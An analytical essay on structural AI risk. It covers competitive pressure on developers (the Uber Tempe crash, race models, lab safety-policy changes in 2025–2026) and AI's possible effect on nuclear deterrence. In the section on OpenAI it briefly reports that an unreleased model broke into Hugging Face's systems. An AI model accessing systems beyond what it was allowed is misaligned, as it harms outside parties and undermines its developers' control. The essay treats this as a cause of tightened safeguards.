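In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas criticised researchers on human extinction for concentrating on spectacular hazards such as asteroids and engineered viruses. They wanted more attention to vulnerability (the weaknesses that turn an event into a disaster) and exposure (how many people are in its way). They also argued that civilisation might collapse through a slow accumulation of ordinary failures. This is close to asking why the slope of an avalanche became so steep. But they were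 writing about catastrophes of every kind and did not single out AI or focus on competition. A society can be vulnerable because its hospitals are bad, even if no one has an incentive to take risks.

*AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* appeared in November 2019, nine months after the Lawfare article, and its wording is very similar. Agnes Schim van der Loeff and colleagues argued that people debating AI ethics looked for individuals to hold responsible for accidents and misuse. They called this the "agency" approach and wanted a "structural" approach to complement it. They focused on AI for problems such as climate change and food security. For example, a program that correctly predicts which farmland will dry out might lead banks to stop lending to the farmers who most need help. They applied the scheme to a new area but said little about military rivalry, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main subject.

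Dafoe, Danzig, Maas and Zwetsloot knew each other's work, so it is hard to tell who influenced whom in 2018. In his research agenda, Dafoe thanked the other three for their help and cited Danzig's report and a paper by Maas on normal accidents in AI. The idea probably circulated in a small community before two authors published it.

### How Dafoe extended the idea in 2020

In a 2020 essay on why people concerned with humanity's long-term future should invest in AI governance, Dafoe distinguished three ways of imagining advanced AI. In the superintelligence perspective, the danger comes from one or a few systems with abilities far beyond those of humans. In the ecology perspective, there is a large and varied population of AI systems, some acting like independent agents and others more like services or corporations. In the third perspective, AI is a general-purpose technology, like steam power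 or electricity, that could transform economies and armies even if no individual system is very impressive.

Dafoe thought that people who worried about superintelligence usually thought in terms of accidents and misuse, while the ecology and general-purpose-technology perspectives drew attention to structural risks. This difference affects where to spend money. If a single laboratory might build a superintelligence soon, the priority is to help that laboratory behave well. If the risks are spread across many industries and governments, the field needs economists, historians, lawyers and diplomats. But superintelligence can involve structural risks too, because Dafoe also thought that developers who believe they are racing to build it would have strong reasons to cut corners.

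Dafoe's best example in the essay was the combustion engine. It contributed to urban sprawl, fast-moving tank warfare, strategic bombing and climate change, and he thought it hard to blame these effects on the negligence or malice of any one person or group. Several engineers were working on engines in the late nineteenth century, so stopping one engineer would have changed little.

Climate change is a good example, because each driver adds a tiny amount to a harm that everyone shares. Tank warfare is a weaker one. Engines gave attackers a general advantage that made attacks like the 1939 invasion of Poland more feasible, and nobody can be blamed for that advantage, but the German government chose to invade.

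Dafoe wasn't the first to make the comparison. In May 2018, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* described AI as closer to the combustion engine or electricity than to a specific weapon. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) later argued that political scientists had paid too much attention to narrow inventions such as nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers, when the deepest military changes probably came from steam, electricity and computers.

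The essay also borrowed the term "risk factor" from the philosopher Toby Ord, for something that makes a catastrophe more likely without causing it directly. Dafoe compared it to smoking, since a policy that reduces smoking can do more against cancer than a similar investment in chemotherapy. Polarised politics, for example, would not destroy humanity, but it might leave democracies unable to handle a dangerous technology. This is a reply to people who think structural harms are too mild or gradual to deserve attention alongside superintelligence, although it doesn't show how large any particular risk factor's effect is.

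Value erosion, the last item in the 2018 agenda, became the more general argument that competition can push people to sacrifice safety and anything else that gets in the way of winning. Suppose two companies run messaging services and neither wants to read its customers' messages. One starts doing so to sell advertising, and uses the money to improve its service. The other can copy it or lose customers. If it copies, privacy is gone and neither company is ahead. If it refuses, most people end up using the service without privacy anyway. This is the selection mechanism from 2015, now used as a warning. Dafoe feared that over a long period it could favour countries, companies or AI systems that are good at competing but have little else of value. He noted that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had written about such a future in 2004.

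Competition doesn't always work this way, because customers will often pay more for a safe car or cot. A reader of the essay raised this point and argued that the real problem is externalities. Dafoe replied that he meant the part of safety that doesn't help a company win. He agreed that externalities make things much worse, but thought contests have one built in. Whatever raises one side's chance of winning lowers the other's, so both put more into winning than they would if they could agree to stop. Dafoe's reply seems right, but it means value erosion is a danger only for things that customers, voters or soldiers don't reward.

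Readers often group these ideas with *What Failure Looks Like*, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published in March 2019, a month after the Lawfare article. Christiano described a gradual catastrophe in which people hand more and more decisions to systems that are good at achieving whatever can be measured, such as fewer reported crimes, rather than what people want, such as less crime. In a second scenario, systems that seek influence spread and eventually fail together. Neither scenario has an obvious villain, and competition makes both worse. But Christiano's systems pursue the wrong goals, whereas structural harm can occur even when every system does exactly what its owner wants.

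### What was new in 2019

The name "structural" was new, at least for AI. Dafoe had spoken of "systemic" risks in May 2018, before he and Zwetsloot wrote about a "structural" perspective in February 2019. The change was useful because "systemic" describes how far a harm spreads, while "structural" describes where it comes from. For example, a single faulty program could cause a systemic disaster in banking without any structural cause.

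Their third heading was also better than Karnofsky's "other risks", which didn't identify what the harms under it had in common. Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave them a common cause, the situation in which people choose, and offered the single-actor test as a rough way to recognise it. None of the older writers had drawn that contrast for AI policy. Jervis had no reason to, and Perrow was responding to people who blamed operators for accidents.

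*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* later said the article "introduced the idea of structural risks from AI". That is generous, since Dafoe's agenda already included the dangers themselves. In his 2022 chapter, Dafoe cited the article for the phrase "structural risk" and, in the same passage, explained value erosion, an idea he had published six months before the article appeared.

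## How does competition lead developers to deploy systems too early?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of existing pressures leading to harm was the death of a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit her in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. A federal investigation and a criminal case followed, so readers can now check their account in some detail.

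### The crash in Tempe

According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, commentators first blamed the car's vision software, but investigations then showed that the car had detected Herzberg early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they worried about how the car compared with competitors' cars and wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit because of its poor market prospects.

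The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, adopted its findings in November 2019, nine months after the Lawfare article. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, describes a more complicated failure. The car was travelling at 45 miles per hour and detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was about 113 metres away. That is several times the distance a car needs for a hard stop at that speed. But the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber's system was built to apply. Uber had ruled out automatic emergency braking and relied on the human operator to step in.

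The operator was looking down at her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It found that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed through poor risk assessment procedures, weak oversight of operators, and no adequate way of dealing with "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing and the fact that Herzberg, who had drugs in her blood, was crossing outside a crosswalk.

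In March 2019 a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, Fortune (2019) reported, but prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to BusinessLIVE (2023).

Zwetsloot and Dafoe dismissed the software's role too quickly. The car detected Herzberg in time but did not identify her correctly. In a later report on the NTSB's findings, Fortune (2019) quoted a statement that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Uber told investigators that its revised software would have identified her and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. If that is correct, a purely technical improvement could have saved her life.

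The evidence for competitive pressure is weaker than the article suggests. The NTSB's summary doesn't mention rivals or the chief executive. Federal investigators found that Uber disabled the automatic braking to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". The engineers may have been worried about how the car would look, but erratic behavior is also an ordinary engineering concern, since a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash behind it. The claim about motives depends on press reports from inside the company.

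The part of the argument about rules has the strongest support. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to apply before testing automated vehicles and to submit a plan for managing inattentive operators. It also recommended that the federal road-safety agency require safety self-assessments from anyone testing these vehicles on public roads. These rules would apply to every company, which is the kind of remedy Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted.

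The crash also gives a mixed result on the single-actor test. A more attentive operator would probably have prevented it. But Uber was relying on people to watch a car that mostly drove itself around the same route again and again. Some of them were likely to stop watching, and replacing one operator would have done little to change that.

### A model of a race

We can't tell from a single accident how much competition matters in general. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, published in a journal in 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman described several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI system, and tried to work out what would make the competitive pressure stronger or weaker.

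Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works properly. If a team chose 0.8 and won, there would be a 20 per cent chance of disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

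Suppose *n* teams compete, and none knows any team's ability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by about that amount divided by µ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The team stops cutting when the gain and the loss balance, at a safety level of µ/(en). If µ is at least as large as en, no team cuts safety.

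This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own ability, and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to a case where µ is 2, which means differences in ability can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any ability | If each team knows its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
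|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous. Having more teams usually does too, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks. But more teams can make the race safer when teams know only their own ability and ability matters a lot, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

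Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make a race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When everyone's ability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team. If enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader's safety level is only 0.3. They thought that developers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard advanced AI would be to build. Developers can now compare their models' test scores within days of a release, so they have probably moved towards the more dangerous columns of the table.

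The model shows that competitors who all want to avoid a disaster can still make one likely. But it assumes that safety slows a team down and that there will be a single winner, and it doesn't show whether real developers are in this position.

### An illustration with two labs

A simplified version with only two labs, i and j, makes the mechanism easier to follow. This is an illustration and not a forecast. Each lab chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and lab i wins with probability

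p = 1/2 − k(s_i − s_j).

The number k measures how much a lab gains by cutting safety. If k is 1, a lab that is 0.1 less safe than its rival has a 60 per cent chance of winning. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety, and lab i's payoff is

p·s_i + (1 − p)(1 − e)·s_j.

The first part is the chance that lab i wins and its system works. The second is the chance that the rival wins and its system works, reduced by however much lab i dislikes that result. When neither lab can do better by changing its own choice, both have a safety level of 1/(2ke), capped at 1. This matches the result of Armstrong and colleagues for two teams that know nothing about ability, with k equal to 1/µ.

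Let k and e both be 1, and suppose both labs start with complete safety, which gives each a payoff of 0.5. If lab i cuts its safety to 0.75, its chance of winning rises to 75 per cent and its payoff to about 0.56, despite the added risk of disaster. Lab j's best reply is 0.625. Lab i then does best at about 0.56, and the two continue down towards 0.5. At 0.5, each lab wins half the time and there is a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Each lab's payoff has fallen to 0.25, even though every cut was the best reply to the other lab's safety level.

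One lab can do little to reduce the risk if the other stays at 0.5. If lab i returns to complete safety, it never wins, so the risk is still 50 per cent. Lab i reduces the risk most by choosing 0.75. It then wins a quarter of the time, and the risk falls to 43.75 per cent. If both labs move to 1, the risk is zero, but each has a reason to go back to 0.75.

The result changes if the rival responds. If lab i commits to complete safety in a way that lab j can see and believes, lab j no longer has to worry about being undercut, and its best choice rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The risk of disaster falls to about 19 per cent, and lab i's payoff is still 0.25, so it loses nothing by committing. A lab that looks powerless when its rival's behaviour is fixed may therefore have a lot of influence if its rival is watching. But the commitment has to be credible, which is hard to achieve when a lab could quietly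 break it.

In this version, a lab gains from cutting corners only when k times e is greater than one half. If e is 0.5, so that each lab thinks a rival's safe win is half as good as its own, the formula gives a safety level of 1 and nobody cuts corners. The same happens if e is 1 and k is 0.5. Nobody has measured either number for real AI companies.

### Later models and an experiment

In recent models of competition, companies can adjust over time instead of choosing a safety level once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, written after Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for developers to "pace the frontier" in September 2026, models two companies that decide how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. The further the leading company gets ahead of safety research, the higher the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits.

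*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that both companies hold back if the danger is high enough. At intermediate levels of danger there are two possible equilibria, one in which both race and one in which both hold back. Which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do. Faster safety research and more patience about profits make restraint easier to sustain.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) says that hidden capabilities make it harder for companies to hold back together, a result it attributes to Fudenberg and Koh. This seems to contradict the 2013 finding that information makes a race more dangerous, but the two models cover different situations. In a race with a single finish, a company that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. When companies are trying to hold back together, each needs to be able to see that the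 other is doing so. Transparency may therefore help companies that have some kind of agreement and harm those that don't.

All of these models assume that competitors calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They analysed the choices of 338 participants, who played in pairs and picked safe or unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff, but each one also made a setback more likely if the player won or tied. The maximum risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

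The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but the 60 and 90 per cent groups did not differ significantly. Players' general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns and found that players were much more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this effect was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for each player's first choice.

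These results fit the two-lab illustration, in which each lab reacts to the other's last move. But the researchers found them after their planned tests had failed, so they should be tested in another experiment. The researchers also kept the amount of competition the same in every group, so the experiment can't show that more competition leads to more risk-taking. The setback affected only the player who took the risk. In an AI race, the damage might fall on people who had no part in it, which would give developers even less reason to be careful.

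### Does competition reward safety?

The race models assume that safety makes it harder to win. A reader of Dafoe's 2020 essay objected that buyers of products such as cars often pay for safety. Another reader replied that carmakers took decades to fit seat belts as standard. The first reader answered that when Ford offered belts for $27, only 2 per cent of its customers bought them, so Ford was giving most people what they wanted.

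The first reader therefore blamed externalities, and thought advanced AI wouldn't be a big problem if it endangered only its developers and their customers. Herzberg's death was such an externality. She hadn't bought anything from Uber or agreed to take part in its tests, and no customer's choice of car could have protected her.

Dafoe replied that competitors can take too much risk even when they are the only ones in danger. He defined competitive pressure as how much a little more effort improves the chance of winning, which is what k measures in the two-lab illustration. There is no pressure if the winner is chosen by lottery, because effort doesn't matter, and little pressure on a company so far ahead or behind that effort won't change the result. Pressure is high when two companies are level, because a small sacrifice can decide the race.

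He compared this to an auction in which everyone pays their bid, including the losers. Bidders can spend a lot competing for a prize that only one of them gets, even though nobody outside the auction pays anything. Similarly, a company could accept more danger to itself to keep up with its competitors.

The reader and Dafoe agreed that competition would probably make AI less safe, but they disagreed about why, which affects the choice of remedy. If the problem is harm to outsiders, a law that makes developers pay for all the damage they cause could remove most of it. If the race itself is also to blame, developers would still have a reason to take too many risks with their own companies, even under such a law. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* treats the two as separate parts of the incentive to race and tries to estimate the size of each, which seems more useful than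 choosing one explanation.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic. They accept that companies have often competed by neglecting safety, as in meatpacking, mining, steamboats and early aviation. But they argue that governments know how to stop this by using inspections, liability or certification to make companies bear the cost of poor safety.

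Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and became the industry leader. Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind after California suspended its permits. Uber had a poor safety culture and sold its self-driving unit. They think safety partly explains these results, and that light regulation helped because companies knew they could lose permission to operate.

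This is good evidence that a market can punish unsafe companies, but Uber faced consequences only after Herzberg had died. The NTSB found that Arizona's oversight was insufficient when Uber was testing there. Self-driving cars are also a favourable case for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because crashes happen in public, it is usually clear whose car was involved, and a regulator can take the cars off the road. Harm from a general-purpose AI model may be harder to trace to one company. Their argument therefore works best for harms that are visible and small enough to learn from, and less well for a disaster that nobody could undo. They also left military AI out of their analysis.

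### What AI developers did in 2025 and 2026

Evidence of what AI companies decide is easier to find than evidence of why they decide it. Much of the evidence concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave people to test new models for safety. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) described a drop from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and sometimes less than a week for later models. One current tester called this reckless. Both outlets linked the cuts to competition, but that is an inference about motive, and the testing times come from people who spoke to a newspaper.

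Competition is not the only possible explanation for shorter testing. Four days after the Semafor article, OpenAI published new safety rules, summarised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company wrote that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up. A small update to a familiar model may need less testing than GPT-4 did, and automated tests are faster. But a company under pressure to release quickly would also have a reason to prefer faster tests, so this explanation doesn't rule out competition.

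Some releases also came without the usual safety documents. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, a document describing a model's tests and limitations, about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without an equivalent document and said that the model was not at the frontier. Outsiders had less information when people began using these models. The companies may still have run the tests and been slow to write up the results.

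The new OpenAI rules also said the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause.

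The clause is a documented plan to respond to competitors, not evidence that OpenAI has lowered any safeguard. Its conditions limit how far the company could go, but a promise to be more protective than a competitor is a weak limit if that competitor is careless. In the two-lab illustration, a lab facing a rival with a safety level of 0.2 does best at 0.35, which is safer than its rival but far less safe than it would be if the rival were careful.

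Anthropic went further in February 2026, when the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's general commitment to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which Dafoe used to direct, explains that the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

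Anthropic itself gave competition as a reason for the change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, attributes the change to "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, Anthropic wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this situation had not yet arisen, so it was responding to what it expected other companies to do. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. In a statement to Business Insider that Firstpost quoted, the company mentioned "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

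Anthropic (2026) gave reasons other than competition when it announced the change. It wrote that its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. It could no longer show that the biological risks from its models were low, but it couldn't show that they were high either, which made it difficult to persuade others to act. It also said that some of the protections it had planned might be impossible for any company to provide alone. As an example, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described the security needed against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible", which would be a problem even for a company with no competitors.

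A company's account of its own motives also deserves some caution, because blaming rivals is easier than admitting that a promise had become inconvenient. Still, the policy's appendix describes conduct that fits the race models closely. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make a strong case for their safety, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their overall standard. In the 2013 model too, a leader can put safety first only while its lead lasts. The policy also leaves Anthropic free to pause in other circumstances.

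The main counterevidence comes from OpenAI in August 2026. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI had determined that another model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused two weeks of training intended to prepare models for release and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. A significant number of research projects also remained paused until they could meet a stricter security standard.

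Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring alone added about 20 per cent in computing overhead. In September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the critical level and needed stronger safeguards for release. The company's 2025 rules required protections for any system at that level during development as well as before release. So OpenAI accepted delays and extra costs while its rivals were still competing, which is hard to explain if competition always overrides safety.

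But OpenAI took these steps after a model had caused harm outside the company. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that visible failures lead to correction, but it doesn't show how careful a developer will be before anything has gone wrong. OpenAI said the measures were not simply a reaction to the breach but part of a wider tightening of standards as its models became more capable.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, that July. OpenAI denied this and said the team still existed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

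## How could AI weaken deterrence without an accident or misuse?

Competition can push a company to release an AI system too early. AI could also put pressure on people who have no part in building it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example was nuclear deterrence.

A nuclear state is safe from nuclear attack mainly because it could strike back. The number of weapons it owns therefore matters less than the number that would survive an attack. A state has second-strike capability if it could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after an enemy attacked first. When all rivals have this capability, none gains by striking first or fears that another would gain, a situation analysts call strategic stability. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, use a definition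 that also requires that no state have an incentive to enlarge its arsenal.

States protect their nuclear weapons by putting them in reinforced silos, hiding them and having plenty of them. An enemy usually knows where silos are, but submarines and trucks can move. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, while Russia and China also have missiles on large trucks that drive between hiding places. The argument about AI and nuclear weapons is mostly about whether these submarines and trucks can stay hidden.

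### From better sensors to an early strike

Satellites, aircraft and listening posts probably already collect more data than human analysts can examine. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment explained how AI might help find missile trucks and submarines. China parades its missile trucks through Beijing, so there are many photographs for training software to recognise them. To find submarines, software might combine several faint signals, such as sound, the slight magnetic disturbance from a steel hull, and the wake on the surface.

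A country with nuclear missiles can't inspect its rival's software. It knows only that the rival has more sensors and better computers and must guess how well they work together, and a cautious government will not assume they work badly. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, wrote that the effect of AI on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries think it can do as on what it can actually do.

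In a crisis, a government that trusts its hidden weapons can wait to find out whether an alarm is real. A government that doubts them may think it has to use them before it loses them. It could strike first, launch as soon as its radar shows incoming missiles, or let officers in the field decide to launch if they lose contact with the capital. The Soviet Union feared an attack that would kill its leaders and reportedly considered a fully automatic system for retaliation. According to Geist and Lohn, it chose a version called Perimetr, which would pass launch authority to field commanders but always required a human decision.

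All of these measures make deterrence more credible and a mistaken war more likely. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. A false alarm like this is an accident, but its danger depends on how long the government feels it can wait before responding.

Even a defensive government might strike early if it fears an attack. Suppose it counts peace as a loss of 0 and an enemy's surprise attack as a loss of 100. If both sides have secure weapons, striking first saves nothing, because the enemy's retaliation also causes a loss of 100. Now suppose that better sensors let the first attacker destroy most of the other side's weapons, cutting the loss from striking first to 30. Attacking is then the better choice if the government thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 30 per cent. The enemy can make the same calculation, so each side has a reason to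 think an attack more likely than before, even if neither wanted a war. These numbers are invented, and no real government would decide on such a calculation alone, but the example shows how technology can lower the level of fear at which attacking seems sensible.

None of this requires malice. Geist and Lohn noted that the United States is interested in tracking the missile trucks of minor nuclear powers, but that Russia and China fear the same technology could later threaten their own. This is the security dilemma that Jervis described. The AI doesn't have to fail either, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed out that the fighting might not involve any AI.

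### Twelve submarines

To see how good the sensors would have to be, suppose a country has 12 missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has the same chance of finding each one, independently of the others.

| Chance of finding each submarine | Average number not found | Chance of finding all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.8 | one in a trillion |
| 50% | 6 | 0.02% |
| 90% | 1.2 | 28% |
| 99% | 0.12 | 89% |

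Even if an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding each of 12 submarines, there is a 72 per cent chance that at least one escapes. Winter-Levy says that a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so attacking would be a terrible gamble. The attacker also has to sink the submarines it finds. If it sinks nine out of ten of those, its chance of destroying all 12 falls from 28 to 8 per cent.

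The defending country may still be alarmed that its chance of losing the whole fleet has risen from one in a trillion to 8 or 28 per cent. No sensible enemy would attack at those odds, because it would need to be nearly certain of success, but some doubt about the fleet's survival is enough to make the defender afraid.

The calculation assumes that the chance of finding each submarine is independent of whether the others are found. If a single method, such as a new kind of satellite radar, had a 90 per cent chance of exposing every submarine and a 10 per cent chance of exposing none, the average number not found would still be 1.2, but the chance of finding all 12 would be 90 per cent. If the method had only a 10 per cent chance of working, the chance of finding all 12 would be 10 per cent, compared with one in a trillion if the searches were independent. A defender should therefore worry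 more about one discovery that would work against the whole fleet than about gradual improvements in each search.

Decoys, by contrast, help preserve deterrence. Suppose the attacker detects all 12 submarines and 36 decoys but can't tell them apart, and can hit 24 targets. On average, six submarines survive, and the chance of hitting all 12 is about one in 26,000.

Land-based missiles also help. If the country has 100 missile trucks and the attacker destroys each with a probability of 95 per cent, about five survive on average, and the chance of destroying every one is 0.6 per cent. If the attacker also has a 28 per cent chance of destroying the submarines, its chance of destroying both forces is below 0.2 per cent. But if both forces rely on the same communications network, an attacker who disabled it might delay both.

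### What analysts expected in 2017 and 2018

Zwetsloot and Dafoe were drawing on an existing debate. In 2017 Keir Lieber and Daryl Press published a study of attacks designed to disarm a nuclear rival. They used geospatial analysis and unclassified models, and summarised the results in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. They estimated that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance in 2017. If the results of separate shots are independent, two warheads aimed at each of 200 silos would have left about 166 intact in 1985 and about two in 2017.

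This improvement came from better navigation and guidance, not from AI. But it made hiding weapons more important, and Lieber and Press thought hiding them was becoming harder too. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great trouble finding Iraq's mobile missiles. By 2017 the United States had better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and could get the data to commanders much faster. Lieber and Press still believed powerful countries could protect their arsenals, but expected weaker countries with fewer weapons to struggle.

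They were less hopeful about cooperation than Zwetsloot and Dafoe. A treaty that cuts nuclear weapons also leaves an attacker fewer targets to destroy, so they thought further cuts could be dangerous. They also expected the United States to keep improving its sensors and precision weapons because it needs them for conventional war, so restraint in its nuclear planning would do little to reassure its rivals.

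Geist and Lohn based their 2018 study on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, where nuclear specialists, AI researchers and officials discussed what might happen by 2040. The participants broadly agreed that advanced AI could seriously weaken strategic stability, but differed on how. In one session, a group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that AI could find an enemy's hidden launchers. Another group, which included an expert on computer-generated fakes, disagreed because it thought states could learn to fool the software.

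Geist and Lohn also described a RAND model of attacks on missile trucks. Even if an attacker knows exactly where a truck is, the truck can drive away while the weapon is in flight. If the flight takes ten minutes, the attacker would need three very large submarine-launched warheads or five smaller ones for each truck. Accurate cruise missiles fired from nearby would need only one or two. A disarming strike therefore depends on nearby weapons as well as good software. Geist and Lohn suggested that states could agree not to base such weapons within a certain distance of each other's launchers, which inspectors could check more easily than they could check an algorithm.

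Geist and Lohn concluded that a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that works. Workshop participants expected the riskiest time to come just after AI made something new possible, when neither side would know how far to trust it. But Geist and Lohn also saw possible benefits. More reliable early-warning systems could reduce false alarms, and better intelligence could make it harder to prepare an attack in secret.

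### Will deterrence hold?

By 2025 and 2026, the disagreement was largely about how much and how quickly AI could change the balance between finding weapons and hiding them.

The most detailed recent case for worry is economic. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that disarming strikes have been physically possible but too expensive to attempt. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cuts the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million, the advantage shifts to the defender. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford radar satellites that watch all the oceans, underwater drones that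 follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space.

Pimpale supports this with the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend between 28 and 48 per cent of their money on research and development and another 21 or 22 per cent on administration and sales. If AI removed all of those costs, the companies would still spend between a third and a half of what they do now. To make hardware ten times cheaper, AI would also have to cut most of the cost of materials, parts and assembly. Pimpale expects some of these savings, since a satellite component that sells for over $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts, but the tenfold estimate depends on nearly everything going well.

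A defender may also be too slow to respond. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. If AI greatly speeds up weapons research, a rival might find a new way to defeat these forces long before their owner could modify them. This is a real problem, but the attacker would also need to build and launch a lot of hardware, and other countries would notice.

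Analysts who expect deterrence to hold point out that an attacker would have to find every submarine and truck at nearly the same moment. Seawater blocks radar, and submarines are now so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. The defender could also hang netting over roads, play recordings of submarine noise or jam the attacker's sensors. Many of these countermeasures are cheap and don't require advanced AI. In the interview, Winter-Levy cited *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025), in which Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

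Sanchez's *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics. Only the use of AI to process sound from passive listening devices offered a real improvement, and it was small. Sanchez found no meaningful near-term threat to the submarines that are now hard to find. This challenges Pimpale's hopes for satellite radar, though Sanchez was judging the near term and Pimpale was imagining a much larger and cheaper system in the 2030s.

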